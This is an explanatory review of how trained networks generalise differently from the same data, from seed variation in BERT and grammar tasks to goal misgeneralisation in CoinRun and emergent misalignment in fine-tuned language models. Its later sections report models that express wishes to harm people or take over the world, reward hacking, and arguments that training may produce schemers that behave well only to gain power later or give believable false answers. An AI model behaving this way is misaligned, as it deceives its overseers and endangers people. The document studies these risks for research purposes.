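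Training runs that agree on the test set but disagree elsewhere are the most direct evidence that a network could have generalised differently. Ordinary training produces both ways of generalising, without poisoned data or a start from memorised labels.

Some spread in test scores is unavoidable because test sets are finite. If a network has an independent 80% chance of being right on each of 100 examples, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points. With 10,000 examples, this falls to 0.4 points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimates how much spread would remain on an infinitely large test set, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of the language model BERT. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the actual test set, and an estimated 0.21 on an infinite one. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. A spread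 in scores is therefore evidence of real differences between trained copies only if it is larger than the noise expected from a test set of that size.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies all started from the same pretrained BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

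Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI test examples. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. This often works on MNLI, where implied sentences tend to share many words with the sentences that imply them. It fails on pairs such as:

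- The doctor visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctor.

On pairs that swap subject and object in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Over the whole category of sentences in which word overlap misleads, it ranged from 5% to 55%. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with less than half a point on MNLI.

The copies that did well and those that did badly seem to have reached distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found the two groups in separate basins of the loss. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that the loss has many minima that training could equally well reach, so small accidents decide which one it reaches. As remedies, they proposed a stronger inductive bias and training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

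### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many solutions that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This becomes a practical problem when those solutions behave differently in use.

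Underspecification differs from another common cause of failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data best. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A network trained on photographs that include these marks must use the ink to get the best test score, so we would expect every copy to fail in the same way on photographs without ink. If the procedure is underspecified, a good rule may score just as well as a bad one, and copies can fail in different ways.

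D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds, then tested each trained network on ordinary test images and on strongly altered versions of them.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

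Sampling noise can't explain the last row, because independent errors on 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points. An engineer couldn't have found the copies that did best on pixelated images by picking those with the highest ordinary test scores, because the two scores were only weakly correlated. Pretraining on a much larger image collection only partly helped. In 30 fine-tuning runs of a larger pretrained network, the standard deviation was only 0.8 points on pixelated images but 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

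Their medical example is a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies from different random starts and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these images than on the standard test set. D'Amour and colleagues found that the smaller sample from the new camera, 287 images compared with 3,712 in the standard set, probably did not account for the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). In a similar study of skin photographs, the copies varied more than chance would readily explain on only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03).

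They also repeated BERT's pretraining five times and fine-tuned each result on MNLI 20 times. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. On HANS and many other tests of shortcuts, networks from different pretraining runs differed systematically. McCoy and colleagues therefore held fixed only one of several possible sets of pretrained weights, and those sets generalise differently.

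### Two grammar rules that fit the same sentences

These studies show that copies differ, but not exactly which rule each copy follows. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used a task where a model's answers reveal which rule it follows. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb (such as "does") to the front. Two rules fit all the training questions. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, and the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary.

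For a statement such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules move "does". They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

- The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

A network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on a test set of such sentences, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. Both score 100% on ordinary test questions.

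The networks also learned to copy statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues varied only these statements between versions of the training data. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the second unicorn sentence. Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in the first. The researchers trained 50 networks on each version, and all of them scored 100% on ordinary test questions. None of the 50 trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule, but the networks strongly favoured it when all the copied statements were centre-embedded.

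The copied statements never show how to form a question, so they must affect the choice of rule indirectly. Qin and colleagues explain that in right-branching sentences, a verb's subject is usually close by, so a network can predict the verb from nearby words. In centre-embedded sentences, the network has to keep track of which subject belongs to which verb, and a tree-like representation does this more efficiently. The network can then use this representation for questions too.

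When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, more runs became unstable. They measured accuracy on the revealing sentences every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes, so a run that went from 20% to 80% and back to 30% would have an average change of 55 points. In unstable runs, this accuracy kept swinging even though the training loss and ordinary test accuracy were steady. Every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%. With some mixes, such as 10% right-branching and 90% centre-embedded statements, the stable runs split between the two rules depending on the seed.

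The results also depended on how many distinct sentence structures the centre-embedded statements had. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the general hierarchical rule. This supports the second remedy of McCoy and colleagues, although a moderate increase in variety can make the outcome less predictable. Qin and colleagues caution that results from artificial sentences may not carry over to larger models.

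### Outcomes with two peaks

If half the copies score 0% and half score 100%, the average is 50%, which no copy scored. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough copies to see the whole distribution of outcomes. In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did not.

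These clusters may explain sudden jumps in ability as models grow. Suppose the chance of landing in the good cluster rises steadily from 40% to 60% as networks get larger. The typical outcome changes abruptly from failure to success once that chance passes 50%. A researcher who trains one network of each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the question-formation task with 80 seeds per setting. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, the three-layer networks' scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied.

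To study a larger language model without pretraining it repeatedly, researchers took Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights and reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies stayed near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while another scored 25% or more. At more than 20% MMLU, every copy scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. With a version of Qwen2.5 three times as large, 10% MMLU was enough for every copy to reach that level.

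The two clusters also appeared in the loss on the MMLU questions, which varies continuously, so they are not just a result of scoring each answer as right or wrong. But the training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 copies, with no sign of two groups. The Qwen experiment is weaker evidence about new conditions than the grammar task, because it mainly shows whether a network had learned an answer format present in its training data.

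### Repeating pretraining from the beginning

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the whole of pretraining. They used five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained nine new copies of each on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With the original models, this made 50 runs. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The only clear outliers were two of the largest models, and their training loss had also spiked.

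The copies agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. For questions with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two copies choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from guessing, since many of the questions are hard for models this small.

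In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models of several sizes, using five copies of each size trained with different random seeds. The copies first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though each was getting better at prediction. Later, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the copies disagreed more at the end than before training. This fits the earlier point that rare inputs barely affect the average loss, so training has little influence on how a model handles them.

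Studies of larger models have fewer runs and give mixed results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between runs, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

Several studies have repeated pretraining to check whether a change to the recipe helps. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models improve if they first train on artificial strings of brackets. Across three seeds, models with three billion weights averaged 54.0% to 54.5% on general benchmarks without the brackets, and 1.7 to 1.9 points more with them. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. The effect on a specific ability can therefore vary with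 the seed even when the effect on the average is stable. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) examines a similar method in several human languages, with models as small as 154 million weights. Each set-up had three runs, and in some set-ups the method helped in one run and hurt in another.

### When the runs agree

Runs may agree only because they share an inductive bias, as in the grammar experiments. All 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule when the statements they copied were all right-branching. The same architecture usually learned the rule from the same questions when the copied statements were centre-embedded, so the 50 matching results did not show that the architecture could not learn the rule.

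Changing the architecture can also reveal other rules that networks can learn from the same data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) covers 270 transformers trained to recognise properly nested brackets. The training data also fit a simpler rule, which only checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and so wrongly accepts ")(". On new strings where the two rules give different answers, 66 of the networks followed the counting rule perfectly. Of these, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two. A study limited to two-layer networks could have missed this outcome even with many seeds.

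Copies can also agree on a wrong answer. HANS includes sentence pairs that test passives. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' copies scored between 0% and 4% on pairs of this kind.

### When the runs disagree

Disagreement is easier to interpret, but it may only mean that some runs had not finished learning. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers switched from the linear rule to the hierarchical one long after their ordinary test accuracy had levelled off, so a network that scores 0% when training stops might have reached 100% with more training.

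Other studies give this explanation some support. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that some small transformers learned a consistent rule other than the intended one, and that longer training and more informative data affected how many runs failed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three language models on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations. The seed made little difference in most cases. The few phenomena on which runs disagreed more also tended to have low accuracy, as we would expect if the models had not fully learned them.

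Incomplete training is a less convincing explanation for the stable runs of Qin and colleagues, which had settled on opposite rules. Zhao and colleagues also trained their question-formation networks for 600,000 steps, twice as long, and still found both outcomes. Even longer training might have led both groups to the same outcome, but engineers have to stop at some point, and people use the solution reached by then.

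### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on the question. To show that a recipe can produce more than one generalisation, two stable runs that clearly follow different rules are enough. To show that a different outcome is rare takes many more. If it has probability q, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of q that n matching runs leave plausible:

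| Matching runs | Highest plausible chance of another outcome |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These figures apply only to runs of the same training recipe, so another architecture or starting distribution might give a different outcome.

Comparing two recipes also takes more runs than most studies use. With a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, as in the BERT study, we need about 23 runs of each recipe for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in average accuracy, and about 90 for a 5-point difference. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which ignores that variation. If the results cluster around two values, the share of runs in each cluster is more informative than the average.

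The choice of test matters as much as the number of runs. A decisive test uses enough inputs to keep sampling noise small, all chosen so that the candidate rules (or, for an agent, the candidate goals) lead to different behaviour. Measuring accuracy on these inputs throughout training, and continuing some runs well past the usual stopping point, would help to show whether the runs reached different final solutions or had not finished learning. If all the runs agree, the next step is to vary the architecture, the pretraining or the other training data.

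For the largest models, repeated runs are mostly too expensive, and a developer could spend the money for ten runs on a single, much larger model. Zhao and colleagues call training many seeds at large scale prohibitively expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of limited computing power. They describe an earlier set of ten Llama-2-7B models, which are not public. Each has seven billion weights and was trained on 210 billion tokens. Each run took about 12 times as much computation as one of the 410-million-weight runs, assuming computation is proportional to weights times tokens.

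Researchers therefore tend to measure variation between seeds on small models and assume it is similar in large ones. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning web text, uses five seeds only at its smallest scale, 400 million weights, and describes this as common practice. Others reuse public collections of repeated runs, as *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) does with Pythia and two similar families. But the effect of size is hard to predict. Larger models agreed more in the Pythia and Qwen experiments, while larger networks in the grammar task split between two opposite rules.

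Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute, and developers could do it even for a very large model. But every copy would start from the same pretrained weights, and the BERT experiments of D'Amour and colleagues show that a different pretraining seed can change how the fine-tuned copies generalise.

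## Training data that fit more than one rule

In the question-formation experiments, two known rules fit the training questions, so the researchers could test which one each small transformer had learned. Other researchers have run similar tests on game-playing agents, then changed the training data so that only one rule fit. The same question applies to fine-tuned language models on a larger scale.

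### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it using reinforcement learning, in which gradient steps make actions that led to reward more likely. The agents trained on 100,000 generated levels, and the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

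When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across seeds. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

The share of coins collected is a misleading measure here, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past the coins it missed, and the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding hazards.

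The agents could have learned to head for the wall behind the coin, rather than simply to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall. Agents reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The training method also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two parts of the network had learned different rules from the same levels, and neither was the intended one.

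Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more random placement helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reported a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it. These changes work because "go right" now misses some of the coins, so it fits the training data less well. They don't show that the agents' underlying preference for running right has changed.

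Other tasks need more examples that separate the rules. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it usually lay in the top left corner. With standard training, the agents went to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10%, and one in which the cheese usually lay on a dish needed about 1%.

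They explain this with a simple bound. Suppose the highest possible reward in any maze is 1, and 1% of the mazes put the two goals in different places. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 of average reward. If training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can stop at the corner rule. So if training favours the wrong rule, it can end there even when that rule fits the training data slightly worse than the right one.

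One remedy is to favour training mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that heads for the corner falls short mainly in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so it gets more practice on those. With this method, 1% was enough in the corner task. The method needs a way to find or create mazes that separate the goals, and a reliable estimate of the best possible reward. In the keys-and-chests task, one version with poor estimates did worse than standard training.

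Sometimes the training data gives no indication of which rule is right. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. The agent had no pretraining, so this preference must have come from some combination of the architecture, the training method and the way the game draws its objects.

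### Emergent misalignment

A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, so it has more ways to fit a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

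Training data made up only of coding requests answered with insecure code fits at least two rules, "write insecure code, and otherwise behave as before" and "behave badly". The data contains no direct evidence about how the model should answer other kinds of requests.

How often the models give bad answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Control models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned.

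Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where fine-tuning on insecure code raised deception by 23.1 percentage points. They also fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code.

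| Model | Weights, in billions | Drop, first seed | Drop, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

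Only two of the 12 models were misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion weights. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (r = 0.67), but with so few models this correlation is only a rough guide.

The choice of training data matters at least as much. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the rate in Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. Harmless data can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some in a model trained to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on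 popular tastes did not have this effect.

Broad misalignment tends to appear late in fine-tuning. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was still almost as aligned as the control, but its alignment then fell sharply. Across the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before any significant misalignment and keep 93% of the task performance on average. The broad change may already have begun by then. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version, though the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure-code control.

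Some of the measurements are fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and explains why a loss of general ability can be mistaken for misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the effect almost immediately, but that most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

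### Narrow and general solutions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning often produces the broad rule when both rules fit the data, in a forum post titled *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They built a model that followed the narrow rule and compared it with one that followed the broad rule.

After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice from other fields to the training data did not produce a model that often gave bad medical advice but answered other questions well. With one part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

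An added penalty worked much better. They trained the model to minimise

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other topics

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The penalty discourages any change to the model's answers outside medicine, and λ sets its strength. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This shows that gradient descent can reach a narrow solution, but only when the objective explicitly favours one.

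With a weaker penalty, some models appeared perfectly aligned on general questions but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show. The researchers therefore compared the general solutions only with those of models that stayed narrow after scaling.

They made the comparison with three kinds of fine-tuning, all applied to one layer in the middle of the model. The simplest trains a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the layer's activations (its intermediate results). The other two use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. This product had rank 1 in one case and rank 32 in the other.

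To measure efficiency, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and plotted the loss on the bad medical advice against the size of the scaled change, measured by its norm. The general solution usually reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow one did. Its lowest loss was also lower than the narrow solution's.

To measure stability, they added noise to each learned change x:

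x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

where y is at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the total length stays the same, so the test changes only the direction. For example, ε = 0.2 keeps 98% of the original change and adds 20% of y. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. The general solution is therefore flatter, at least for this kind of change.

In a final test, the researchers started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. The model drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

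In most experiments on inductive bias, researchers observe which solution training reaches and infer a preference from that. Here, the researchers had both solutions for the same model and data, so they could directly measure the properties that gradient descent may favour. The efficiency test is similar to the minimum-norm preference of linear models, but applies to the change made by fine-tuning instead of to the weights.

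However, the two solutions do not fit the training data equally well. In a linear model, gradient descent stays at any solution that fits perfectly, however large its norm. The drift back to the general solution suggests that the narrow one still had training loss to remove. The experiment therefore partly measures ordinary reduction of the training loss, not only which of two equally good fits gradient descent reaches.

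A model that gives bad advice on every subject fits bad medical advice better than one that gives bad advice only on medicine. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that this is because the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and incurs a high loss when it fails to. The training loss on an answer is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose a broadly misaligned model gives every bad medical answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.22. A narrow model might give 0.9 to 95% of them but only 0.001 to the 5% it fails to recognise as medical. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but so is its average loss, at 0.45.

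A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that a narrow model could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researchers had not yet tested the explanation. A narrow solution may also be unusually hard to express with the small changes they used. A steering vector adds the same numbers for every question, so only later layers can limit its effect to medicine. The rank-32 result reduces this concern, but the post does not compare the solutions when all the weights can change.

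The amount of data also affected the outcome. Training repeatedly on about four examples at rank 1, or 15 to 25 at rank 32, could produce a narrow solution without a penalty, though the model then gave bad medical advice much less often. This resembles the finding on grokking that memorising is the more efficient solution when there are few examples.

### Changing the context and keeping the answers

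Using a method they call inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues changed what a model learned without changing the answers it was trained on. During training, they added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that asked for the trait they did not want the model to learn. They removed the prompt for testing.

In a simple experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

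The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and unpopular tastes. In all three, the model became much less misaligned on general questions, but it still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the prompt. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment fell from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

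Tan and colleagues tested whether any extra text would have this effect, for example by making the training conversations look different from the test ones. They used a placebo prompt that was worded much like one of the successful prompts but did not mention errors in the code, and it did not prevent misalignment. A prompt that described the errors and the one about malice both prevented it, so the meaning of the prompt matters.

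Their explanation is that the prompt already makes the model more likely to behave maliciously, so the model needs to change less to produce the bad answers, and training affects its behaviour less in other contexts. This also explains why Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused less misalignment when the user had asked for the code for educational purposes, since writing it in response to that request isn't evidence of bad intent.

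Inoculation does not reliably remove an unwanted trait, because the model may still have learned to show it in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts could bring out misaligned answers after inoculation. Surprisingly, one of these prompts was "You write secure code".

### Existing concepts or small changes?

These results have two common interpretations. One is that the pretrained model's concepts determine how it generalises, since it already has a general concept of bad behaviour that narrow examples activate. The other is that the optimiser determines this, because gradient descent tends towards whichever solution requires the smallest change to the weights.

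A small calculation shows how the two could work together. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two numbers, u and v, which both start at zero. The badness of the model's answers is 10u + v on medical questions and 10u on all others. The factor of 10 means that the pretrained model represents general badness strongly, so a small change to u has a large effect. Now we train the model to reach a badness of 10 on medical questions. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm, as it does in any linear model:

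| Badness on medical questions | Badness on other questions | Final u | Final v | Result on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10u + v | 10u | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| u + 10v | u | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the pretrained model represents bad medical advice strongly and general badness weakly. The optimiser favours small changes in both rows, but how large a change each rule requires depends on what the model has already learned. The model therefore becomes broadly bad in the first row and gives bad advice only about medicine in the second.

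Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution needed a smaller change to the weights than the narrow solution but changed the model's outputs more. Its KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow solution, even on medical questions. A preference for small changes in behaviour would therefore have favoured the narrow solution. The preference for small changes to the weights leads to broad misalignment only because pretraining has made general badness reachable with a small change, and Soligo and colleagues do not explain why pretraining has this effect.

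The clearest evidence that existing concepts matter comes from models whose weights do not change. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Afonin and colleagues in which putting examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt produced broad misalignment in 2% to 17% of answers. Examples of insecure code in the prompt had no effect, so existing concepts alone do not explain the result that started this line of research.

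Tan and colleagues tested the role of concepts more directly by creating new ones. They first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers. The prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well than an instruction to use capitals, and it is unclear why. What a model learned earlier can therefore change how it generalises from the same answers, though not always reliably.

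Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations for each test question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. These predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, a substantial share given that the activations contain no information about the fine-tuning data. But the same model showed different patterns of misalignment after training on different datasets, so its earlier state does not fully determine the outcome.

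To test the optimiser's role, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They found no run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but was clearly better aligned. The small differences between runs shrank as they sampled more answers, as we would expect from noise. This is consistent with a strong preference for the general solution, but changing the schedule is a mild intervention that does little to alter how the optimiser measures a small change.

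Fine-tuning may also weaken a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned before fine-tuning tended to lose more alignment. Comparisons with secure code and popular tastes show that the content of the data has its own effect, but a raw misalignment rate can include both effects.

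A reader of the post on narrow misalignment pointed out that GPT-4o had written the group's bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful. Fine-tuning might simply recover that instruction, which is shorter than a rule that applies only to medicine. The chemistry forum answers are some evidence against this, because people wrote them without any such instruction and the bad ones still produced more misalignment than the good ones.

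None of these experiments changes the optimiser's bias towards particular solutions while keeping the pretrained model fixed. An experiment could do this by fine-tuning copies of the same model with gradient descent, Muon and an evolution strategy, stopping them at the same training loss, and comparing their answers to general questions. If all the copies were equally misaligned, this would suggest that the model's existing concepts matter more than how each optimiser measures the size of a small change.

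## Arguments from the number of fitting solutions to the behaviour of advanced AI

Some researchers argue that advanced AI systems will probably have goals their developers did not intend. They reason that many goals would lead an AI to behave well in training but few of those goals are intended, so training will probably produce an unintended one. This is usually called a counting argument.

### The argument and its authors

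Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI safety, wrote *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training will produce schemers. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can later gain power as a means to some other goal. Carlsmith describes a strict counting argument and a hazy one.

In the strict version, a non-scheming AI needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because power is useful for nearly all of them. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, and, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

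In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think that training avoids them. This version makes no exact comparison, and Carlsmith admits that it is "not especially principled", but he finds it more convincing. Both versions assume an AI that pursues goals, understands its own training and would actually benefit from scheming. Carlsmith thinks that much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some form of this argument.

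Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in a Q&A in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these preferences could get the barn painted. The preferences would lead to different behaviour only in other circumstances, for example once the AI had become much more intelligent.

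Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has compared the number of possible models in three classes. In his comparison, the smallest class contains models with an exact copy of the intended goal. A larger class contains models that refer to a description of the goal, which they can do in several ways. The largest class contains models that have some unrelated goal and behave as intended for strategic reasons.

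### Two policies that fit the same answers

Paul Christiano's example in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) involves only two candidate solutions. Developers train an AI to do a task, such as making money for them, and also to answer questions about the world. They train it only on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that it will then tell them everything it knows. For example, if it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when they ask.

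An AI following the intended policy answers honestly and as well as it can, while one following the instrumental policy gives whatever answer will score well, for instance by predicting what a person would say. Both policies do well on the training questions. But on questions that people could not answer on their own, an AI following the instrumental policy may give the wrong answer that people would believe, even if it has the information to give a better one.

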